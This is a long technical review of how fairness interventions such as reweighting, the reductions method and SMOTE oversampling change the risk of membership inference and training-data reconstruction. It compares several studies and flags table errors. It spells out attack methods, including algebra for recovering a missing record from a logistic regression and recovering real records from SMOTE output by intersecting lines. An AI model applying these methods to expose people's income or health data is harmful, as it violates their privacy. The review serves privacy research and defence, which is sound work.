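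Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* that trained models leak information in a similar way. They compared a record's loss before and after an update, using either the difference or the ratio. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated it with 10 more. An attacker who saw only the updated model could tell the new pictures from unused ones with 52% accuracy, and seeing both versions raised this to 79%. That accuracy fell to 70% when the update contained 320 pictures.

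These figures don't apply directly to the experiments by Tian and colleagues, who trained both versions on the same photographs. In an update, by contrast, only the second version has trained on the new records, so the loss on those records falls sharply.

But many real corrections do change the data. A company might respond to a complaint about bias by collecting more photographs of the group its model misclassifies. Anyone with both versions of the model could then use an update attack to find the new records, which would come mostly from that group. A company might also discard records from the majority. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites earlier work showing that deleting people's data can put them at greater risk if an attacker has the models from before and after the deletion.

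New records can be especially exposed when they differ from the old ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles, then updated it with 50 pictures of kinds it had seen less of or not at all. A larger shift toward these kinds raised the attack's accuracy from 55.9% to 68.7% when they were hard for the old model, such as birds after cats, but lowered it from 68.5% to 56.2% when they were easy, such as dogs after cats. They think a model has to fit individual pictures more closely when its old rules do not work on them. A group that a model often misclassifies may resemble the hard case, although the study did not test demographic groups.

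### Who could see both versions

*When Fairness Meets Privacy* describes how an attacker could get a model's scores from before and after the correction. The attacker could monitor a public prediction service over time, since companies may have to keep correcting bias to comply with the law, or could report bias to force the company to change the model. Partners in a joint project might already have access to several versions.

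If the company replaces the old model, though, the attacker must already have submitted the right person's photograph and saved the score. The attack is easier if old versions remain in use. Jagielski and colleagues note that companies often send updated models to users' phones, where someone could keep a copy of each version. Tian and colleagues' attacker also needs data similar to the training data and has to train shadow models for both versions, which doubles that part of the work. A public face-analysis service that returns precise scores and announces its fairness updates would be a plausible target, and much easier to attack than a bank that only tells applicants whether they qualify for a loan.

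### Errors in the published tables

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* gives two sets of LiRA figures for the same CelebA setting. Its main results list true positive rates of 0.6%, 0.2% and 1.2% for the unconstrained model, the fair model and both. A later table, which varies the imbalance between groups, lists 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% for the same nine-to-one ratio. The 2023 paper also has this second set but labels it as results of the score-based attack, so the figures are probably in the wrong column of the extended paper's table.

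The attribute inference results also differ, with the later table giving 58.2%, 50.2% and 78.9% instead of 56.5%, 47.5% and 75.2%. The two sets of results could come from separate training runs, although they differ by several times the stated margins of error. Both tables show the same pattern.

Two other entries look like copying errors. At a ratio of 75 to 25, the extended paper gives 58.7% for the score-based attack on the unconstrained model, the same figure as in the row above, while the 2023 paper gives 56.7%. This makes the combined attack, at 58.3%, look worse than an attack on the unconstrained model alone. At 85 to 15, attribute inference from the fair model's scores is 83.6% accurate, while in every other row its accuracy is between 47% and 51%. None of this changes the main conclusions, but small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

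### Defences

Tian and colleagues suggest three ways to restrict what an attacker sees, but report no measurements for any of them. Releasing only the fair model prevents an attacker from comparing it with the earlier version, provided nobody outside has seen that version. They point out that companies often have to keep old versions for audits, but those archives need not be public. Truncating scores hides small changes. At one decimal place, a fall from 0.78 to 0.72 disappears, but a fall to 0.58 does not. Truncation also makes the scores less useful to doctors or others who rely on them.

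Releasing only labels would hide the scores. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if an attacker sees only whether each prediction is right or wrong, access to the earlier version of an updated model does not help. Their proof assumes that the earlier version was not trained on the records in question. In Tian and colleagues' model pairs, the earlier version was trained on those records, so the proof does not show that releasing only labels would stop their attack.

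They did test one defence, differentially private training. With ε = 0.85, the success of the score-based attack on both CelebA versions fell from 60.6% to 53.4%, and LiRA's true positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.1%, no better than chance. The success of attribute inference from both versions' scores fell from 75.2% to 57.3%. The noise added during training also made the networks less accurate. They were still fairer than the unconstrained model, but less fair than networks corrected without noise.

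## An audit across methods, and why studies disagree

Chang and Shokri found that a fairness constraint raised privacy risk, while Tian and colleagues found that attacks on fair models alone were less successful. The two studies used different data, models, interventions and attacks, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Suleymanov and colleagues later tested five interventions on three kinds of model and found that privacy risk rose in some cases and fell in others. For example, the reductions method gave the largest falls in risk for random forests but did poorly on decision trees and small neural networks.

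### What the audit covered

The audit used ten versions of six real tabular datasets, and synthetic data generated with Chang and Shokri's procedure. Three of the real datasets are the bank, COMPAS and law school records that Chang and Shokri used. The others are records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a second law school dataset with only three features, and MEPS, an American survey of medical care with 138 features.

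The decision trees had a maximum depth of 10, as in most of Chang and Shokri's experiments. The neural networks were small, and their training stopped early to limit overfitting. The random forests averaged the votes of 100 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Suleymanov and colleagues limited the depth of these trees to half the number of features. That allows two levels for the three-feature law data, six for COMPAS and 69 for MEPS, a limit that can hardly restrict the trees. Some forests are therefore too simple to memorize much, while others can memorize almost everything.

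The five interventions were:

- reweighting by group and label;
- synthetic data, which adds artificial records until favourable outcomes are equally common in each group;
- disparate impact removal, which alters features so that they reveal less about the protected attribute;
- the reductions method;
- calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that adjusts the probabilities of a finished model.

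Three attacks measured each subgroup's privacy risk as balanced accuracy, averaged over 20 runs. Two of them, including Chang and Shokri's, apply a loss threshold to each subgroup, and the third is a modified version of LiRA.

### Results by intervention

The paper shows the subgroup risks only in charts, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. Reweighting and synthetic data slightly lowered the risk for trees and networks, though synthetic data raised it for some subgroups in networks. Disparate impact removal raised the risk in some cases and lowered it in others. Post-processing brought the risk close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that the reductions method may increase the risk for simpler models, which agrees with Chang and Shokri's results for trees.

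Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than three percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33 points. The table shows the accuracy of decision trees on new records from six subgroups.

| Subgroup | No intervention | Synthetic data | Impact removal | Reweighting | Reductions | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set: minority negatives | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
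| Synthetic set: majority negatives | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Bank: subscribers under 25 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Bank: non-subscribers under 25 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| COMPAS: white defendants who reoffended | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| COMPAS: non-white defendants who reoffended | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

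The post-processing column helps to explain the low risk. On the synthetic set, the adjusted tree was right about 5% of the negatives and 95% of the positives in both groups, so it must have labelled about 95% of people positive. This satisfies equalized odds, but the predictions hardly depend on the person, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from them. The effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets. On MEPS, no subgroup lost more than one percentage point, and one gained eight.

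In the bank data, the ordinary tree recognized young subscribers better than older ones (0.58 compared with 0.51). The reductions method slightly narrowed this gap, but only by recognizing young subscribers, the smallest subgroup, less well. Their figure fell to 0.46, while the figure for older subscribers stayed at 0.51. Reweighting widened the gap, with 0.43 for young subscribers and 0.57 for older ones. If the privacy risk of young subscribers also fell, the reason may be that the tree fitted them less closely. Checking this would require the tree's accuracy on their training records, which the paper does not give.

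The results for synthetic data on COMPAS also call for caution. Suleymanov and colleagues count COMPAS among the datasets where this intervention worked well, but in the experiments with Chang and Shokri's attack, trees with and without it had the same accuracy in all four subgroups, to two decimal places. The intervention may have added few or no records in those experiments.

### One pair of bell curves for a whole subgroup

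The original LiRA, which *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* also describes, fits a separate pair of bell curves to each record. The 2026 audit, according to its method section, instead pools the scores of everyone in a subgroup and fits one pair of curves to them. The attacker then compares a defendant's score with those of the subgroup's average member and non-member, rather than with the same defendant's scores in other models.

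The effect is easiest to see in a subgroup with two kinds of record. Suppose 90% are easy, with average scores of 3.2 in models that trained on them and 3.0 in models that did not. The other 10% are unusual, with average scores of 3 in models that trained on them and 0 in models that did not. Every individual curve has a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives an unusual record a score of 2.5, the record's own curves give a likelihood ratio of about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. The pooled curves, with means of 3.18 and 2.70, give a ratio of only 1.1, because a score of 2.5 is ordinary for the subgroup as a whole.

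| Curves fitted to | Privacy risk of the subgroup | Members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each record | 0.58 | 7.5% |
| The whole subgroup | 0.56 | about 0.1% |

Pooling barely changes the average, but it hides the people who are most exposed. No score in this example gives a pooled ratio above about 1.6, so the attacker can never be confident about anyone. If a fairness intervention greatly raised the risk of a few unusual defendants, the audit's version of LiRA could miss it.

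The released code may differ from this description, because Suleymanov and colleagues used Google's TensorFlow Privacy library, whose version of LiRA fits curves to each record. The paper leaves little doubt about the intended method, though, since it presents the restriction to subgroups as its extension of LiRA.

Comparing a record with others is a reasonable shortcut if the others are similar to it. *An Efficient Subpopulation-based Membership Inference Attack* (2022) proposes subtracting the average score of similar records from the target's score, which avoids training shadow models. The method selects records whose loss should be close to the target's. A category such as "white students who passed the bar exam", which covers about four-fifths of the law school data, is far too broad for this.

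### Are small subgroups really the most exposed?

Smaller subgroups had a higher privacy risk whatever the intervention, which was the audit's most consistent finding. Part of this pattern comes from the two threshold attacks, which choose each threshold on the same records they then classify, as Chang and Shokri did. This bias would make small subgroups look more exposed even if the model leaked nothing.

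In response to concerns about small samples, Suleymanov and colleagues point out that results varied little over the 20 runs, but repetition does not remove small-sample bias. They also note that the three attacks agree. Some agreement is to be expected, since all three compare a record's loss or confidence with the rest of its subgroup. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that different attacks can pick out different training records, and that attacks using similar signals pick out more of the same records.

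The three attacks also targeted different models. On the synthetic data, ordinary trees classified 88% of majority negatives correctly in two of the set-ups but only 65% in the set-up for Chang and Shokri's attack. That set-up reserves a large part of the data for choosing candidate thresholds, which may have left fewer records for training.

The finding probably still holds. The audit's LiRA attack shows the same pattern, and it is less prone to this bias because it takes its curves from shadow models. The influence argument also gives a reason to expect this pattern. But the charts don't reliably show how much more exposed the small subgroups are.

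### The three studies side by side

Shaham and colleagues report that some studies find a trade-off between privacy and fairness, while others find that the two go together. The three main studies of how fairness interventions affect membership inference differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Chang and Shokri | Tian and colleagues | Suleymanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tabular and synthetic | Mostly photographs of faces | Tabular and synthetic |
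| Model capacity | Trees of depth 5 to 15, small networks | Image networks of several sizes | Trees of depth 10, forests of widely varying depth, small networks |
| Leakage before correction | 0.51 to 0.73 by subgroup, for trees of depth 10 | 0.55 to 0.76 on average, for face networks | Lowest for networks and highest for forests, on Bank and MEPS |
| Main intervention | Reductions method | Fair mixup, with four others on CelebA | Five methods at three stages |
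| Results reported for | Each subgroup | All records together | Each subgroup |
| Attack | Best loss threshold per subgroup | Score-based classifier, and LiRA per record | Best loss threshold per subgroup, and LiRA per subgroup |
| Main metric | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, and true positives at a low false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
| Effect of fairness | Risk rises most for the subgroup the model serves worst | Risk falls | Depends on the model and intervention |

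The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The two that tested the reductions method on trees of depth 10 both got unfavourable results, and the two that tested reweighting on neural networks both measured a drop in risk. The clearest conflict is over fairness constraints on neural networks. Chang and Shokri found small increases in risk on two of three real datasets, and the audit's results were also poor, but the constraint that Tian and colleagues tested lowered the attack's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.7%.

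Making a model fairer also had opposite effects across studies. In Chang and Shokri's experiments on synthetic data, the risk for minority-group records with negative labels rose as the fairness constraint tightened. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, fairer versions of the CelebA network were harder to attack.

Model size alone does not explain this. When the same paper repeated the comparison with two standard image networks, the attack's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.2% for ResNet18 and from 55.2% to 52.2% for VGG.

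### Differences that could reverse the result

Averaging over all records can alone reverse the sign, as it does in Chang and Shokri's synthetic experiment. The mean privacy cost there was 0.069 for minority negatives, but −0.015 for minority positives and −0.02 for each majority subgroup. Because minority negatives make up only 2% of the records, the average over all records is −0.017. If Chang and Shokri had reported only that average, they would have concluded that fairness improves privacy. For their law school trees, the rise was 0.107 for white students who failed but only 0.009 overall.

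Experiments with handwritten digits show how much an average can conceal. *Why Train More?* (2023) describes training data that mixes ordinary digits with a few unusual ones, each the only one of its kind. A loss-based attack scored 0.50 over all the data, no better than chance, but 0.82 on the under-represented digits. (The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member.)

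Another problem is that one gender made up 90% of the training photographs in Tian and colleagues' experiments but only half of the test photographs. If the non-members came from that test set, an attacker could do better than chance by detecting gender, even if the network memorized nothing. Suppose the unconstrained network is right about 95% of the majority and 80% of the minority, whether or not it trained on them. It would then be right about 93.5% of members and 87.5% of non-members. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the network is right would have a balanced accuracy of 0.53. A correction that equalizes accuracy between the genders would lower this to 0.50 without changing how much the network memorizes.

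This could account for part of the fall from 59.8% to 53.2%. It would also explain why LiRA, which usually beats simpler attacks, was only 51.5% accurate on the same unconstrained network. LiRA compares the network's output on each photograph with other models' outputs on the same photograph, so the gender balance should matter much less. Its accuracy still fell slightly after the correction, to 50.8%, and its true positive rate fell too, so some of the improvement in privacy is probably real.

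For tree-based models, the form of the output may matter as much as the fairness constraint. An ordinary forest gives a score based on its trees' votes, and each tree trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the training records. Suppose a tree always votes for a record's true label if it trained on that record, and votes for it 90% of the time otherwise. The forest's score for the true label is then about 0.96 for a member and 0.90 for a non-member, a difference an attacker can exploit.

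The reductions method mixes yes-or-no decisions, so a fair forest would classify both records correctly and the difference in their scores would disappear. For a single tree, the effect can go the other way, because a mixture of several trees gives more detailed scores than one tree. The output format alone could therefore raise the measured risk of trees and lower that of forests. Neither study tested this hypothesis, but it fits the pattern in the audit.

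The type of constraint could also explain the forest results. Suleymanov and colleagues mention demographic parity and equal opportunity as examples of constraints the reductions method can enforce, but do not specify which they used. They report a learning rate of 0.001 but do not report a tolerance. A deep forest that fits its training data already satisfies equal opportunity on that data, but it may have to misclassify some training records to satisfy demographic parity, which would reduce memorization.

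Researchers also disagree about whether fairness interventions move minority records closer to the decision boundary or further from it. In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed how a defence against one risk affects others, and proposed overfitting and memorization as the common causes. They expect fairness training to make the model memorize some minority records and so bring them closer to the boundary, where membership inference works better. Suleymanov and colleagues expect reweighting to move minority records further away. Both can happen, depending on whether the model finds a general rule for the minority, so it would be worth measuring how far new minority records are from the boundary.

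### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The law school data would suit such an experiment, because Chang and Shokri found their largest effect there and small models train quickly. For each type of model, researchers would train four versions on the same records:

1. an unconstrained model;
2. a mixture without a fairness constraint, whose models use the fairness weights shuffled among the records;
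3. a mixture from the reductions method, with a stated constraint and tolerance;
4. a single model with stronger regularization and no fairness objective.

Auditors would attack every version with LiRA fitted to each record, once with access to scores and once with only yes-or-no answers. Members and non-members would need the same mix of groups.

If the third version leaked more than the second about white students who failed, the constraint would be the cause. If the fair forest leaked less than the ordinary one only when the attacker could see scores, the output format would explain the audit's result. The fourth version would have to match the fair network's accuracy to test the result for image networks. If its risk fell as much as the fair network's did, regularization would be enough to explain the fall.

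Exposed individuals show up at low false positive rates, which are difficult to measure in small subgroups. There are only about 225 non-members among the white students who failed, so mistaking one of them for a member already gives a false positive rate of 0.4%. Researchers would have to combine many runs to measure a rate of 0.1%.

### Links between people in graph networks

Fairness can also expose connections between records. A graph neural network makes predictions about the nodes of a network, such as people or scientific papers, using information from the nodes they are linked to. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, studied individual fairness, the requirement that similar nodes receive similar predictions. They measured the similarity Sᵢⱼ of two nodes by the share of neighbours they have in common, and added a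 penalty to the training loss that is proportional to

Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where yᵢ and yⱼ are the predictions for the two nodes and the sum runs over all pairs.

To find out which nodes are linked, the attacker compares the predictions for two nodes and infers a link if the predictions are close. Fairness interventions help the attacker in three steps.

1. Two nodes have a similarity above zero only if they are linked or share a neighbour, so the penalty pulls only those pairs together.
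2. In a large, sparse graph, few unlinked pairs share a neighbour. If each of 3,000 people has four links, a person shares a neighbour with about 12 of the others, or 0.4%. (The paper's formula for this share leaves out a factor of roughly the number of nodes, but the share is small either way.)
3. The average distance between linked nodes therefore shrinks, while the average distance between unlinked nodes hardly changes. The two kinds of pair become easier to tell apart.

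Zhang and colleagues tested this on three citation networks with three types of model. The table shows how much the penalty changed the attack's score, as a percentage of its original value. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a linked pair above an unlinked one.

| Citation network | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +1.8% | +2.0% | −1.5% |
| Citeseer | +1.9% | +2.4% | −0.3% |
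| Pubmed | +3.5% | +1.5% | +3.4% |

The risk rose in seven of nine cases, but never by much. The theory assumes that linked nodes tend to have the same label. On two graphs where this tendency is weaker, the score rose 2.2% on one and fell 15.6% on the other, a credit dataset whose nodes are people.

They also proposed a defence that adds false links between nodes with different predicted labels late in training. With the GCN model on Pubmed, it reduced unfairness by 31% and left the attack's score almost unchanged, whereas the penalty alone reduced unfairness by 85% and raised the score by 3.5%. Accuracy was 85.4% with ordinary training, 83.4% with the penalty alone and 81.6% with the defence.

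This result is only partly comparable with those of the three main studies. Group fairness affects links less directly, because it does not use them to decide which predictions should be similar. Zhang and colleagues caution that another definition of similarity might give a different result.

### Generative and federated models

The three main studies did not test language models, other generative models or federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. Duddu and colleagues note that language and image generators can reproduce whole training records word for word or nearly pixel for pixel, and that duplicate records and large model capacity make this more likely. Some fairness interventions create duplicates, so a developer who balances the training data by repeating the few available texts from a small language community could make those texts easier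 to extract. Adding new texts from the same community would improve the balance without that particular risk.

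## Reconstructing training records

Unlike membership inference, record reconstruction can reveal someone's income or diagnosis, even when their presence in the training data is already known. Researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful reconstruction. The survey *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines reconstruction as recovering a whole training set, but the theory most relevant to fairness interventions concerns recovering a single missing record.

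### Solving for a missing record

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the exact parameters of the finished model and every training record except one. They prove that this attacker can use simple algebra to recover the missing record from a logistic regression. Their proof gives all records equal weight, but the argument also works when a fairness intervention weights them unequally.

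Let pⱼ be the model's probability that record j has a positive label, yⱼ its true label (0 or 1) and wⱼ its weight. At the optimum, the gradients of the weighted losses sum to zero:

Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼ = 0.

A penalty on large coefficients would add a term that the attacker can calculate. Moving the unknown record i to one side gives

wᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = −Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼ.

1. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side and calculates it. Call the result v.
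2. If the model has an intercept, the first entry of every xⱼ is 1. The first entry of v is therefore v₀ = wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ).
3. Dividing v by v₀ gives xᵢ, and the weight cancels.
4. The sign of v₀ gives the label. It is negative if yᵢ = 1 and positive if yᵢ = 0.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, in units of $10,000, and the attacker finds v = (−0.4, −1.28). The missing borrower earned $32,000 and repaid. If the lender had given her a weight of 5 and the model had fitted her better, v might have been (−0.5, −1.6), which gives the same answer.

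The attacker needs to know the other records' weights, which may depend on the missing person's group and label. With two groups and two labels there are only four combinations, so the attacker can try each one and keep the candidate for which v₀ equals wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ).

Balle and colleagues point out that the attack works equally well whether or not the model overfits. The attacker recovers the record exactly even from the unconstrained model, so a fairness intervention cannot increase the risk from this attack.

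### When the parameters are noisy

Fairness weights start to matter when the attacker has only approximate parameters, for instance because the developer rounded them or added noise. The calculated v then contains an error e, whose first entry is e₀, and the error in the recovered features is approximately

(e − e₀xᵢ) / (wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)).

The denominator is the record's weight times its residual, which is the difference between the model's predicted probability and the true label. The reconstruction is therefore more precise when the record has a larger weight or the model fits it less closely. In the lending example, suppose the error in the income entry of v is 0.02 and e₀ is zero.

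| Weight | Probability of the true label | Weight × size of residual | Error in recovered income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | $500 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.00 | $100 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.40 | $500 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | $2,000 |

Reweighting helps the attacker if the fit stays the same, but a good enough fit more than offsets the larger weight. The table holds e fixed, although e also depends on the weights of the other records. If a group has its own parameters and a uniform weight, e grows in proportion to that weight and the two cancel, as they do for influence.

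Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, give a more general measure. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the parameters of a linear model and calculate a leakage score η for each record. An attacker who knows the rest of the data and uses an unbiased estimate cannot recover any value in the record with a variance below 1/η². For the features in a weighted logistic regression, η is the size of the matrix

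(wᵢ/σ) H_w⁻¹ [(pᵢ − yᵢ)I + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢθᵀ],

where I is the identity matrix and H_w is the weighted Hessian, here a sum over records. Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident of the true label. The matching term for the label has no residual in it, so a close fit protects a person's features better than their label.

In linear regression, even a record's features can remain exposed when the model fits the record closely, because the second term becomes xᵢθᵀ, which does not shrink with the residual. Hannun and colleagues found high leakage scores for handwritten digits across the whole range of losses, so a low loss did not guarantee a low score.

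They also reduced the differences in leakage with an algorithm that repeatedly lowers the weight of high-scoring records until all the scores are equal. For a logistic regression that tells planes from cars, the mean score fell from 0.32 to 0.25 and its standard deviation from 0.15 to zero, while accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 79.1%. A fairness intervention may need to do the opposite and give more weight to the records of unusual people whom the model misclassifies. The study reports accuracy only for the whole test set, so the effect on accuracy for particular groups is unknown.

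### Neural networks and forests

An attacker can't recover a training record from a neural network by solving a simple equation, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to do the reconstruction. The attacker trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus a different extra image. The second network learns to produce the extra image from a shadow model's parameters, and the attacker then applies it to the real model.

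On handwritten digits, the reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.0089 per pixel, compared with 0.0232 for the closest image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 0.0049 and 0.0291. The digit classifier's accuracy on training images was less than one percentage point above its accuracy on new ones, so the attack worked without obvious overfitting. However, the attacker needed to know the random weights from which training started. Without them, the reconstruction errors rose to 0.0695 on digits and 0.0931 on CIFAR-10, worse than using the closest known image.

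*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that searches for the dataset most likely to have produced a given forest. It uses information that standard software stores with the model, and the attacker doesn't need to know the other records. When every tree had trained on all the records, with some randomness in the choice of features, the attack could reconstruct the dataset completely. When each tree had trained on a random resample, it could still recover most of the dataset. The forests were trained without a fairness intervention, and where the whole dataset can already be reconstructed from an ordinary forest, an intervention can't expose any more of it.

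### How SMOTE exposes the original records

Oversampling can expose records much more directly, because it writes information about real people into new rows of data. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, is one of the most popular methods. It picks a random record xᵢ from the rarer class, picks one of its k nearest neighbours xⱼ in the same class (k is usually 5), and creates

x_new = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ),

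where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The new record lies on the straight line segment between the two real ones. SMOTE repeats this until the classes are the same size.

Suppose a minority class has three people, described by age and income in thousands of dollars: A (30, 20), B (40, 50) and C (60, 30). A company keeps these records secret and releases nine synthetic ones.

| Segment | Synthetic records | Line through them |
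|---|---|---|
| A to B | (32, 26), (35, 35), (37, 41) | income = 3 × age − 70 |
| A to C | (33, 21), (45, 25), (54, 28) | income = age/3 + 10 |
| B to C | (45, 45), (50, 40), (58, 32) | income = 90 − age |

An attacker who notices that the points fall on three lines can extend the lines until they cross. The first two cross at (30, 20), which is A. The other crossings are B and C.

*SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an attack called ReconSMOTE. The attack finds groups of at least three synthetic records on one line, calculates where the lines cross, and keeps only the crossings where three or more lines meet. It requires three lines because, with more than three people, lines between unrelated pairs can also cross. The attacker needs one synthetic dataset and must know that SMOTE produced it. Every record the attack returns is real if the features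 are continuous, no three real records lie on one line, and k is at least 3.

The share of real records it finds depends on how many synthetic ones lie on each segment. If the majority class is r times the size of the minority class, that number averages (r − 1)/k. Ganev and colleagues prove that the expected share is at least

(kq − 2)/(k − 2),

where q is the probability that a segment has three or more synthetic records. Take the lender with 480 men and 20 women who repaid, and suppose it uses SMOTE to bring the women up to 480. With k = 5, each segment has 4.6 synthetic records on average, q is about 0.84, and an attacker who sees only the synthetic women can expect to recover at least 73% of the real ones. With fewer women to start from, each segment would carry more synthetic records and the share would be higher. The people who are rarest in the data are therefore the easiest to reconstruct.

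### Releasing the data or only the model

Ganev and colleagues tested their attacks on eight standard datasets of 336 to 11,183 records. The attacks targeted three kinds of release, namely the synthetic records alone, the augmented dataset of real and synthetic records, and a classifier trained on the augmented data. The table shows the share of real minority records that ReconSMOTE recovered from the synthetic data, averaged over 25 runs. It also shows the score of a membership inference attack on a small neural network when the network was trained on only the real data and when it was trained on the augmented data. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a model trained with a given minority record above one trained without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

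| Dataset | Majority records per minority record | Real records recovered from synthetic data | Membership attack, real data only | Membership attack, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli proteins | 8.6 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Abalone, first version | 9.7 | 62% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Car ratings, first version | 12 | 83% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Solar flares | 19 | 95% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Car ratings, second version | 26 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
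| Yeast proteins | 28 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mammography | 42 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Abalone, second version | 130 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 85% | 0.58 | 0.68 |

ReconSMOTE made no false reconstructions on any dataset and took less than three minutes on a laptop. An augmented dataset is even less private, since it contains the real records and the attacker only has to pick them out. When three records lie on a line, the middle one must be synthetic, and a second attack used this rule to find every real minority record with almost no mistakes.

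The usual privacy checks did not detect the risk to training records. One common check uses a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, and only about 1% of the records the classifier labelled real were real. A company that relied on this check could wrongly conclude that its data were safe to publish.

Releasing only the classifier reveals much less. The membership attack's average score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 with SMOTE, but it changed by no more than 0.06 on four of the datasets, and the attack recovers no records. SMOTE may even hinder the attack by Balle and colleagues. The synthetic records SMOTE creates depend on the missing record and on random numbers the attacker does not know, so the attacker cannot calculate the right-hand side of the equation. Simple copying does not cause this problem, because 24 copies of a record act like a weight of 24.

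Differences in method may explain the apparent conflict between the rise from 0.58 to 0.68 and the audit by Suleymanov and colleagues, in which synthetic data slightly lowered membership risk for trees and networks. Ganev and colleagues attacked up to 100 minority records one at a time, comparing models trained with and without each record, whereas the audit averaged over subgroups and pooled their scores. Many of the synthetic records in the SMOTE experiments also came from very few real ones.

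Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, show how oversampling weakens a formal guarantee for a model. If N new rows are copies of n₁ minority records, a learning algorithm that guarantees ε on the data it receives guarantees only

ε × (⌈N/n₁⌉ + 1)

for the original people, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lender adds 460 copies of 20 women, so the factor is 24. With ε = 0.1, the most accurate possible membership attack on one of these women goes from a balanced accuracy of 0.525 to about 0.92. For SMOTE, the factor in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features, because one record can be a near neighbour of many others and so affect many synthetic rows. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower.

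### Limits of the SMOTE attack

Small changes to the data can defeat ReconSMOTE. On the yeast data, it still worked almost perfectly after Ganev and colleagues added noise of up to 10⁻⁷ to each column. At 10⁻⁵, it recovered at most 10% of the records, and at 10⁻³ it recovered none, though Ganev and colleagues expect that much noise to make the data less useful. Rounding the released values should disturb the lines in a similar way, but moving points slightly off a line does not make them private, and a membership attack might still succeed.

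The attack also uses only numerical columns. On two datasets that mixed numbers and categories, it recovered the numerical part of nearly every record but not the categories, which usually include race and sex. Some versions of SMOTE do not place new records on lines. The version that Rosenblatt and colleagues analyse draws a separate u for each feature, so a new record can fall anywhere in a box with the two real records at opposite corners.

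These details matter for fairness because SMOTE balances labels rather than demographic groups, and researchers have adapted it in different ways. Fair Oversampling, from *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022), uses SMOTE's mechanics to balance both labels and protected groups, and draws neighbours from the whole minority class. If it interpolates as SMOTE does, its synthetic records should leak in much the same way. Fair-SMOTE, from *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021), enlarges every subgroup to the size of the largest. Despite its name, it creates records using a technique from differential evolution, an optimization method that typically adds a multiple of the difference between two records to a third. The new records need not lie between two real ones, so ReconSMOTE would not work on them without changes. Ganev and colleagues did not test either method.

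### Direct tests of fairness and reconstruction

The survey by Duddu and colleagues includes one experiment on group fairness and reconstruction. They predicted that fairness would make reconstruction harder because a fair model's outputs differ less between groups and so carry less information about each person.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 15,470 census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trained it once normally and once with adversarial debiasing, which penalizes the model if a second network can infer race or sex from its outputs. The attacker trained a third network to reconstruct the person's ten attributes from the model's output. As predicted, the reconstruction error was higher for the fair model (0.95) than for the ordinary one (0.85). With 20 or 30 attributes, the error did not differ significantly between the two models.

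However, the attacker tried to recover attributes of people who were not in the model's training data. The experiment therefore measured how much a prediction reveals about the person it concerns, which has little to do with memorization. Any memorization caused by fairness training could make reconstruction easier, as the survey notes, but this test could not detect that. The fair model was also less accurate (78.0% compared with 84.4%), so its outputs may have been less informative for reasons other than fairness.

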